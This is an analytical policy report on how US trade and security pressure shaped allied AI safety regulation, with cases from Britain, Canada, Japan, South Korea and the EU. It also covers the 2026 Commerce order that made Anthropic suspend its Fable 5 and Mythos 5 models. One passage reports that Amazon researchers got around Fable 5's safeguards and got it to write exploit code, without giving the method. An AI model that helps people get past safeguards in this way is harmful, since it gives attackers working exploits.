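Britain's digital services tax is not a rule about frontier AI. It had been an American grievance since Trump's first term, and in May 2025 American negotiators called it "discriminatory" in USTR's *U.S.-UK Reach Historic Trade Deal*. Britain's finance minister later decided to keep the tax, which raises about £800 million a year. Soon afterwards, the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*, which quoted a British official calling the suspension "hardball negotiating".

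The two governments had provided for this issue linkage in the text of the technology deal, which made the deal depend on progress with their wider trade agreement. Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) reports that American officials cited Section III when they suspended the deal. AI cooperation under the deal thus came to depend on resolving a dispute over taxes and food. The damage to safety work was limited, however. In the same month, the United States hosted Britain and the other members of the network of AI institutes.

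Talks on the deal resumed in early 2026, but the two sides still could not agree on the tax or online safety. Companies have since abandoned some of the promised investments. Kirkwood reports that Burnham's government said in August it was willing to discuss the tax, though it apparently wanted to keep the tax until a global arrangement could replace it. British campaigners urged Burnham not to give up the tax to please Trump. Like the European backlash, their campaign defended digital sovereignty and had little to do with safety rules for frontier AI.

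Britain also looked for other partners. In June 2026 Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested that Britain and the EU explore a technology partnership like the American one (Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Byrne's committee a three-step plan for gaining leverage. Britain would first secure enough chips, then buy them from more suppliers, and finally make its own in a few areas where it is strong. Narayan had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips and approached the alternative suppliers Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova. All three are American, so buying from them would make Britain less dependent on Nvidia but no less exposed to American export controls.

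### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, after advisers criticised the previous government for "unfettered tech boosterism". Days before he took office, British diplomats were assuring Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

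In September, Burnham told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on frontier AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Despite this disagreement over global rules, Burnham used the same trip to announce a defence partnership on AI with the United States (Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*).

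In Britain, pressure for an AI law was growing. In a Lords debate in June, a peer wanted a committee of both Houses to examine a bill covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a law with heavier duties for riskier systems. It wanted to ban some uses, require prior approval for other dangerous ones, and have a single regulator able to punish companies.

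Narayan replied at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, since it lacked the computing capacity to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. Breese (2026) asked lawyers about this in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*. John Buyers of CMS thought Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer that copies without permission mainly risks a lawsuit from the copyright owner. He found "nothing framed specifically at frontier models" in British law. The government stressed the role of existing regulators in its formal response to the committee on 20 November.

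The government's tone changed within days. A cyberattack, probably carried out with AI tools, hit the Department for Work and Pensions. On 29 November the AI Security Institute sent Burnham a letter, and he had the institute publish it the next day. The institute warned in the letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

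On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for the "Manchester Compact" that he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
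- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

The third aim would matter most, because it could turn the institute's voluntary testing into something other governments expect of every developer. But Burnham did not say what would happen to a developer that refused testing. The institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and the leaders' summit in Manchester is not until November 2027. The G20 works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, China and Russia, could block the compact or remove its substance.

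Asked about a domestic AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the government has no timetable for a bill. A reasonable argument for this order is that a British law would cover a market of about 70 million people, and American developers could respond by releasing their models there late. Britain would also face any American retaliation alone. Washington would find it harder to call a British law discriminatory if it were based on principles the G20 had already agreed on.

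Waiting also has drawbacks. Other governments have less reason to trust an offer from a country that has not imposed binding rules on its own market, and Burnham himself accepted that safeguards might have to start before the summit. Unlike Chancellor Schmidt at the Bonn summit, Burnham hardly needs foreign demands to overcome opponents at home, because his party has a large majority in the Commons and most British voters want regulation. His main obstacles are abroad, and a G20 text would remove them only if the United States signed it.

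*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) links Burnham's warning to the attack on the welfare department. The timing fits, and the institute's letter gives a second immediate reason for the warning. Neither involves a dispute with the United States. American influence more plausibly explains why Burnham left out a domestic law than why he spoke up.

### Canada's lapsed bill and repealed tax

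Canada tried to regulate AI earlier than Britain. Its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, with duties for "high-impact" systems and fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue for the worst offences. The government argued that the country's data economy needed rules to earn citizens' trust and stay compatible with foreign markets (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025, *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*). The bill stalled in committee, where companies and civil society groups criticised it. It lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office.

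The US government therefore did not cause the bill to fail, although it may have made the Canadian government less eager to revive it. Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Many Canadian companies also wanted this.

Canada, by contrast, agreed to drop its digital services tax immediately after a specific threat from Trump, and there is no good rival explanation for the timing. The tax took 3 percent of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June. Two days later, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. The concession did not bring lasting goodwill, and Trump broke off talks again in October over a television advertisement against tariffs.

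Britain faced similar pressure over a similar tax and kept it. The obvious difference is that about three quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States in 2024, compared with roughly a sixth of Britain's. The comparison suggests how much pressure each country can withstand, but it doesn't show whether either would give up a safety law as readily as a tax, which a government can replace with other revenue.

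### Japan's and South Korea's AI laws

Japan considered strict AI rules before choosing milder ones. In February 2024, a working group of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed legal duties, including outside testing, for developers of the most advanced models, with penalties. By the end of that year, a government panel had settled on a lighter approach. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but contains no fines.

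Washington had little to object to in Japan's AI law. Japan was negotiating over American tariffs when Parliament passed it, but the panel had made the main choice before Trump took office. Japanese governments have often preferred guidance to penalties in technology policy, and the current government wanted companies to use more AI. Japan is therefore almost no evidence that American coercion lowered allies' ambitions for AI policy, even though coercion would have produced the same outcome.

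South Korea passed a stricter law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Providers of "high-impact" AI must manage risks and arrange human oversight. Developers whose models exceed a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, must assess and reduce safety risks. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

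American trade groups complained about parts of South Korea's AI law, but the American government's main demands concerned other digital policies. In November 2025, as part of a trade deal, South Korea promised that its rules on online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies. The AI law took effect on schedule two months later, but fines were delayed. Korean start-ups had asked for more time to prepare, which explains the delay at least as well as American pressure does.

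South Korea thus enforces a law on frontier models while about 28,500 American troops help defend the country. This is good evidence that a dependent ally can legislate on AI safety, but weaker evidence that it can constrain a developer, because a $20,000 fine is negligible to a company that spends billions of dollars on a model. Washington may have left the law alone because it costs American companies so little.

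### Comparing the four allies

| Country | Dependence on US trade and defence | Access to American models | Domestic safety politics | AI law by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Moderate for trade, high for intelligence and nuclear missiles | Its institute tests many of them before release, with no legal right to do so | Strong in polls and Parliament | No frontier law |
| Canada | Very high for both | Mostly as a customer, with some developers of its own | Prominent scientists, but little agreement in Parliament on a bill | Bill died in January 2025 |
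| Japan | Moderate for trade, very high for defence | Mostly as a customer, with some developers of its own | Weaker than the wish to promote AI | Law without fines |
| South Korea | Moderate for trade, very high for defence | Mostly as a customer, with stronger developers of its own | Enough for a broad majority in parliament | Law with very small fines |

The need for access to American models predicts which of these countries have frontier AI laws somewhat better than military dependence on the United States or domestic support does. Britain has the most to lose from offending American developers, because its institute's work depends on their goodwill, and it has been the most reluctant to legislate. With only four countries, this could easily be a coincidence. Military dependence is a poor predictor because South Korea relies on American troops more directly than Britain does, yet it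 has a frontier law and Britain has none. Domestic support is also a poor predictor, since Britain has the most visible campaign for a law.

The cases are also a poor sample because each attracts interest for something that happened there, and quieter allies such as Australia or Norway might show a different pattern. Comparing them can disprove sweeping claims, such as the claim that an American ally cannot pass an AI safety law, and can show that three of the main decisions, in Canada, Japan and South Korea, came before Trump took office. But it can't show how much American pressure lowers the chance of a law, or separate the effects of dependence on trade from those of dependence on access to models.

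### Influence or lowered ambition

Those who think quiet alignment served Britain well can point to its institute. In the June debate on Parallel Parliament, a peer cited former government adviser Matt Clifford's view that the institute is world leading and helps make Britain a global leader. The institute has found vulnerabilities in American models that a confrontational government might never have seen. Burnham was also able to telephone the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the weekend before his statement and press them on their own research findings.

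Britain's experience may also have reached American policymakers. In July 2026, Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* described British and EU testing as a source of lessons for the Trump administration, which was then preparing a voluntary testing framework. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp and has worked with the British government and the EU, recommended starting from specific threats, such as biological weapons, and relying on several independent checks. If Britain had passed its bill in 2025, Washington might have treated the institute as a foreign regulator and ignored what it had learned.

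But the administration may not have learned the lesson on offer. Axios reported that it developed its framework as models became more powerful, which was reason enough to do so. Canal also described British officials leaving suddenly for jobs at OpenAI, so some of the expertise that is supposed to give Britain influence is moving to the companies whose models it tests.

The argument that Britain lowered its ambitions starts with the government's abandoned promise of compulsory testing, which would have given the institute legal power where it was weakest. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* treats the delay of the bill and the refusal to sign in Paris as part of an effort to align with Washington and avoid tariffs. If so, Britain got little in return. The United States still suspended the technology deal, threatened tariffs over digital taxes, and in 2026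 delayed British access to advanced models.

Alignment with Washington seems to have given Britain access to companies more than a say in American policy. Any such influence should have been most visible when Washington made decisions about British testing, but in the summer of 2026 British politicians were complaining about delays. Nobody can rule out that things would have been worse without alignment. How much ambition Britain lost in exchange depends on whether the bill would have passed without Trump. The copyright dispute might have delayed it anyway, but a short bill on testing alone could have avoided that dispute, and the government had planned such a bill before it chose to wait.

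## Disputes over access to models and chips

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers the same day, so US allies lost access too. The order made a developer withdraw a model, which none of the joint declarations of 2023 to 2026 is known to have done.

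### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations that look for and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

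The order covered anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, including people inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

| Who lost access | Why | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign users of Fable 5 | The order barred them | 1 July |
| American users of Fable 5 | Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners | 1 July |
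| Anthropic's foreign employees | The order barred them, even in the United States | The government exempted them for Mythos 5 on 26 June |
| American organisations using Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspended the model for everyone | The government approved a first group on 26 June |

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The order therefore changed the safeguards, but the benefit was probably small, because Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

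There is little sign that Washington meant to punish its allies. It cited national security, and President Trump was also feuding with Anthropic, which he called "woke". But hostility to Anthropic doesn't explain everything. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

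The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

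It is also doubtful whether someone who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, but a user of Fable never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.

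The government's best reply is that a rival could use access to a model for distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

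This technical question matters greatly to allied governments because, if the department's reading is correct, the department can cut an ally off from any American model by writing privately to the developer, without a vote or public notice. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Allies would also know what to expect under such a law.

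### The response at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the order. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined them for lunch on the last day. The Europeans mostly avoided the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic and asked for access to American models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called it a matter of "mutual interest" that Europeans could safely use the best models. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington but said Europe also had to catch up.

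The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use restricted models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that this would serve American interests because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected progress within weeks.

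Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney concluded instead that countries needed to "build out and diversify". He said in Dublin, on the way to the summit, that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" (Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

The summit also produced some safety coordination. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to share data and "impartial evaluations" of AI models and to work on common standards for assessing them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, and Canada supported the idea. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nothing binding came of it.

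The dispute therefore didn't stop allies from discussing joint rules, and may even have given them a reason to. But it also left them asking Washington for a favour. A government that hopes to become a trusted partner has less reason to press the Trump administration for stricter rules. Washington could also grant that status, and the access that comes with it, only in exchange for lighter enforcement of the AI Act, though there is no public evidence that it has tried.

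### What outside testers lose

Government institutes need access to a model to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release, but the order then barred the institute's British staff from using it. Anthropic's foreign employees, who presumably include safety researchers, also lost access.

The Amazon report is a good argument for having many testers. Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found another way past them. If only the American institute can use a model, its foreign partners must either accept its results or have none, which is a lot to ask during a dispute about whether they can trust the American government.

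The EU's difficulties began before the order. Anthropic had first shared an earlier version of Mythos mainly with American partners, along with Britain's institute (heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*). A Commission spokesman warned that the EU would secure access, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two sides were still negotiating when the order came (Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*).

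The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agency also had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

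The American order explains only part of this delay. It lasted 18 days, although Anthropic was still coordinating with American officials about foreign partners when the order ended. Anthropic's earlier choice of partners and the long negotiations over secure access explain much of the rest. Britain's institute, which has no legal right to any model, gained access months before an EU agency backed by the world's strictest AI law. The Commission could not enforce that law until August, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of good relations with a developer than of the weakness of legal powers.

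### The case for restricting access

Mythos 5 is dangerous if misused. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Each organisation with access is another place where a spy could steal a password or read the model's answers. Delaying wider access by a few weeks can also give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. Europeans accept part of this argument. One source involved in the ENISA talks said they needed a framework "guaranteeing secure access" (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

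These are good reasons to limit Mythos, but weaker reasons to cut off Fable. Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable does, and American export controls cannot stop anyone from using them, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out. A European company that loses Fable might switch to a Chinese model within a day, and neither the US nor the EU would have much influence over how the developer tests that model.

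Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous, since the order barred a British government tester but not an American criminal. The Commerce Department could have exempted allied institutes on condition that they tested the model at secure sites. This was probably feasible, because the department wrote an exemption for selected organisations within two weeks. Exempting a handful of institutes would have added little to the risk of theft.

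### Chip controls and Pax Silica

Allied governments were arguing about chips long before access to AI models became a dispute. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) traces the disputes through three American administrations. Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its best chip-making machines to China, despite the company's objections. It later tried to extend the controls to parts for those machines, which would have affected the German companies Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF.

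The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 caused even more resentment, because it sorted allies into classes. Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy, but faced stricter licensing than other EU countries. European leaders also feared that the rule would break up the EU's single market, since companies could not freely move chips between member states.

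Trump repealed the rule, but his policy has been hard to predict. In 2025 his administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them, reportedly in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump also said that Nvidia's most advanced chips would be reserved for American companies, which would exclude allies as well as China. After the United States widened its controls on Chinese companies that September, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, which also hurt European manufacturers.

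Calcara and Meyers see three competing purposes in these controls: protecting security, helping American industry, and gaining leverage in trade deals. This confusion could harm AI safety because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to help enforce any limit on training frontier models, and they have less reason to do so if they suspect that the United States will give up the controls in its next deal with China.

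Pax Silica is the main American attempt to organise this cooperation. The United States launched it in December 2025 to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain. By April 2026 Sweden and Greece had joined but the EU had not. It was unclear whether the United States had left the EU out or European governments had chosen to stay away. The Netherlands hesitated to join a group that sidelined the EU. The EU joined later in 2026.

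In November, the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact and wanted partners to endorse it in San Francisco on 15 November. According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), EU governments objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence", and risks to their freedom to regulate.

The objections are probably connected. A government that signs a vague text cannot be sure what it has promised, and Washington could later argue that a European testing rule breaks the promise. The word "superintelligence" makes the text vaguer. Researchers generally use it for AI far beyond human ability, while Trump has used it more loosely, and the AI Act instead regulates "general-purpose" models and "systemic risk". A commitment on superintelligence could therefore cover today's models or none at all.

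The November dispute is one of the clearer cases in which a disagreement over AI rules complicated cooperation on something else. EU governments shared the American worry about depending on China for materials and chips, but they objected to the wider pact, partly because they did not trust Washington to leave their laws alone.

### Greenland and the Tech Sovereignty Package

Much of this distrust comes from disputes outside technology. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, identifies the turning point as Trump's attempt in early 2026 to take over Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. Macron told French ministers that the consequences of violating an ally's sovereignty would be "unprecedented". Scott argues that the crisis hardened European officials' determination to rely less on the United States.

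The Commission announced its Tech Sovereignty Package in early June, before the order against Anthropic. It proposed building advanced chips and AI computing centres in Europe, supporting European cloud and AI companies, and using more open-source technology, which anyone can copy and adapt. The proposals did not name the United States, but von der Leyen said Europe could not "afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids.

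The Greenland crisis probably did more to strengthen support for the package than to inspire it. Von der Leyen had championed digital sovereignty since 2024, and Europe's economic worries were older. The best test would be to compare drafts from before and after January 2026. If the crisis mattered much, the later drafts should include more funding or stricter limits on foreign suppliers.

Scott draws partly on workshops he ran for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. At one in June, participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. They learned, for example, that a European government had tried an open model from outside the EU and found serious, unexpected biases. Scott also reports that many policymakers privately say more unites Brussels and Washington than divides them, although neither side can admit it in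 public.

Off-the-record testimony can reveal motives that officials would deny on television, but not how common those motives are, because readers don't know how many people spoke, for which governments, or whether they had any power over the decision. People who accept an invitation to discuss transatlantic relations are also likely to value them. The workshops are therefore good evidence that some officials agree with their counterparts but feel unable to cooperate openly, though they offer little evidence that the dispute over Greenland caused any particular policy.

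### Would distrust create more frontier developers?

Allies who no longer trust Washington may build their own frontier models, which is worrying because more developers would then be racing and each would be harder to restrain. The theory of weaponised interdependence predicts that such allies will build their own models, and there is some evidence for this. In early June, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies. The Next Web reported that the French bank BNP Paribas and the developer Mistral began work on a European alternative to Mythos while the EU was still trying to get access to it.

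Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) reports that the EU lacks the chips, infrastructure and home-grown models to compete on equal terms. The Commission's largest programme, InvestAI, aims to raise €200 billion from public and private sources, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so one gigafactory could be enough for a single model.

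Leading developers need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training, and they have to train a better model again within months. Scott notes that OpenAI, Amazon and Google have together earmarked hundreds of billions of dollars for infrastructure, while the EU's biggest computing projects struggle to get started. European governments also disagree about how far to go in replacing American suppliers. France is keen, but Poland and other eastern countries are reluctant to offend the United States, which protects them from Russia. In polls, more Germans considered replacing American services unrealistic than realistic. Europe would also have to buy most of the chips from American companies, so Washington could slow any project it disliked.

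A European developer that stayed well behind would add little to the race. In the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, with decisiveness set to 5, a competitor whose performance is 0.2 below the leader's wins 27 percent of the time. A competitor 0.8 behind wins less than 2 percent of the time, so the leader has almost no reason to cut safety to stay ahead of it. The model has only two competitors, but the same logic should hold for a distant third. The fear that a European developer would intensify the race would be much more serious if Europe nearly caught up.

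Open models are a more immediate concern. The Commission wants open-source technology to be a counterweight to American AI, but nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. If models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026, a developer a year behind the frontier could still release a dangerous model. The AI Act gives some protection because its duties on models with systemic risk also apply to open models.

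Supporters of European capacity can reply that it would give allies more influence on safety. A government with its own models can criticise Washington without fearing that it will suddenly lose access. It can also offer to restrain its own developers if the United States does the same, which a country with no frontier developer cannot do. In Putnam's terms, a government with its own models could walk away from a weak agreement more easily.

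That assumes the government would use its stronger position to ask for safety. A national champion might persuade it to do the opposite. In 2025, Mistral's chief executive was among those who asked the EU to suspend the AI Act, although the company signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models soon afterwards. A European developer close to the frontier would have more to lose from strict rules and more influence over the governments that write them.

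Allies could get much of the benefit by investing in testing instead. Britain's institute became influential without a British-owned frontier developer, by employing skilled people who could examine other countries' models. A well-funded European institute with secure computers and a legal right to test models sold in the EU would cost a small fraction of what a frontier programme costs, and would not add a competitor. It would still depend on American permission to test models that developers had not released in Europe, so it would need an agreement with Washington guaranteeing access even during a trade dispute.

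## American safety politics and criticism from allies

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened a hearing on AI by asking whether the United States would keep its tradition of entrepreneurial freedom or "adopt the command and control policies of Europe". Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle much of any federal AI law. A federal law would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whereas European governments can only set conditions for their own markets. If comparisons with Europe made Congress less willing to pass such a law, the EU's AI Act could reduce safety in the United States more than it increases safety in Europe.

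### Europe as a warning

Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records Cruz's argument at the hearing that Congress and President Clinton regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s, while European governments regulated it heavily. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and that the American one was now more than 50 percent larger. He attributed nearly all of the difference to technology and shale energy, and said the country faced the same regulatory choice with AI. Later that year he said that Europe's "prior approval" rules had "killed the tech industry", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*.

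Europe is weak in technology, but these figures are poor evidence that regulation is the cause. They depend on exchange rates, and Britain, an EU member in 1993, has since left. Adjusting for price differences removes most of the gap in total output, though Europeans still produce less per person. European start-ups also have less venture capital than American ones and face a market divided by language and national law. The AI Act can't have contributed, because its duties on general-purpose models began three months after the hearing.

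"Prior approval" is also a poor description of the AI Act, because a frontier developer doesn't need a licence to launch a model.

The comparison was still effective at the hearing. When Cruz asked how harmful it would be to go down "the road of the EU" and require prior approval, OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that it would be "disastrous", according to Coconote, an automatic transcript. Two years earlier, Altman had suggested to another Senate committee that the government license powerful models. OpenAI's commercial interests and the change of president probably explain this reversal better than anything European governments did.

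Democrats at the hearing also distanced themselves from Europe. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said nobody there was proposing "European-style pre-approval", Tech Brew (2025) reported, before he asked Altman about self-regulation. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington was more interested in working with allies and called for a "tech NATO" of five leading democracies to set "the rules of the road". But she wanted the group to keep out equipment with government back doors, such as Huawei's, and said little about testing frontier models.

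Americans were already using Europe as a warning before Trump returned to office. Before the AI Act was final, an article by CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States would endanger its lead by copying European rules or by pausing AI development. A pause would be very different from the AI Act, most of which deals with ordinary uses such as hiring, but grouping the two lets a critic of one discredit the other.

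### A complaint about foreign agents

In November 2024 Cruz went further and asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations were illegally influencing American AI policy. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register. Cruz's main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), the Centre's staff had lobbied officials, commented on federal proposals and spoken at a Senate forum, and a draft NIST guideline cited the Centre's work several times.

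Cruz based his case largely on where the Centre and its directors were located and on the Centre's research collaborations with Britain's AI institute. The Centre denied wrongdoing (Digital Watch's *Senator Cruz questions foreign influence on US AI policy*).

Cruz also objected to cooperation between governments. He cited an April 2024 agreement between the American and British institutes to align their tests, the British institute's planned office in San Francisco, and a conference it was about to hold there with the Centre. Technical exchange is usually the least controversial level of coordination, but he presented it as a way for foreigners to write American policy.

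The letter is the clearest case of an American politician treating AI safety as a foreign cause. Its practical effect is hard to establish, partly because it went to an attorney general who had two months left in office. The following June, the Trump administration told the American institute to oppose burdensome foreign regulation, but Vance had already taken that position in Paris, so the letter may not have influenced the instruction. It may have done more damage by making American groups wary of working with British ones. Nigerian women's groups had a similar fear when they asked Western campaigners to stop writing letters.

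### The order against state laws

The United States had no federal law on frontier AI, so the states became the main place to pass one. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws by adding a moratorium to the federal budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz defended the moratorium by praising America's "light-touch" treatment of the internet over Europe's "heavy-handed" one, and argued that Democrats were ready to repeat Europe's mistakes (The Daily BS, a conservative website, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, after Republican senators and governors objected that it would override state laws protecting children and musicians.

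Congress failed to pass a moratorium again that autumn, as DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) recounts. Trump then acted alone. In the executive order of 11 December 2025, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces, he told officials to:

- set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court;
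- publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days;
- withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws;
- draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except on subjects such as child safety.

In the order, Trump complained of a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes, of laws that force "ideological bias" into models, and of states regulating beyond their borders. American officials make the same complaint about the AI Act, but Trump did not mention Europe in the order. The foreign threat he described there is a race with unnamed "adversaries". When he argued for a single federal standard in public, he named China, which he said would otherwise "easily catch us" (ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*).

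The exception for child safety is good evidence that he was trying to satisfy the Republicans who had rebelled in July, partly over that issue.

### Did the European label defeat any bill?

The best-known American safety bill to fail was California's SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if their models caused serious harm. Technology companies strongly opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said that it overreached and applied strict standards to basic functions, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Opponents could argue against the bill on the basis of costs, open models and start-ups, without mentioning the European Union.

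Broader state bills offer stronger evidence that the label matters. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks legislation, counted 33 bills similar to Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. That law resembles the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses more than any other American law does. None of the 33 made much progress, and Colorado delayed its own law. But safety bills aimed at frontier developers, though there were only a dozen in nine states, made a "spectacular comeback" after the defeat of SB 1047.

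The bills that most resembled European law may have failed because of whom they burdened, rather than because they seemed European. Rules on hiring or lending burden thousands of local employers and banks, while frontier rules burden a handful of very rich companies. This simpler explanation also fits the EU, which delayed its rules on high-risk uses and kept its duties on frontier developers, although its politicians had no reason to fear being called European.

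The label may have had more influence on what supporters proposed. The CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills stalled, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Schatz's remark suggests that at least some Democrats had ruled out compulsory approval before the debate began. The votes cannot show how many would have supported compulsory approval if the EU had never passed the AI Act.

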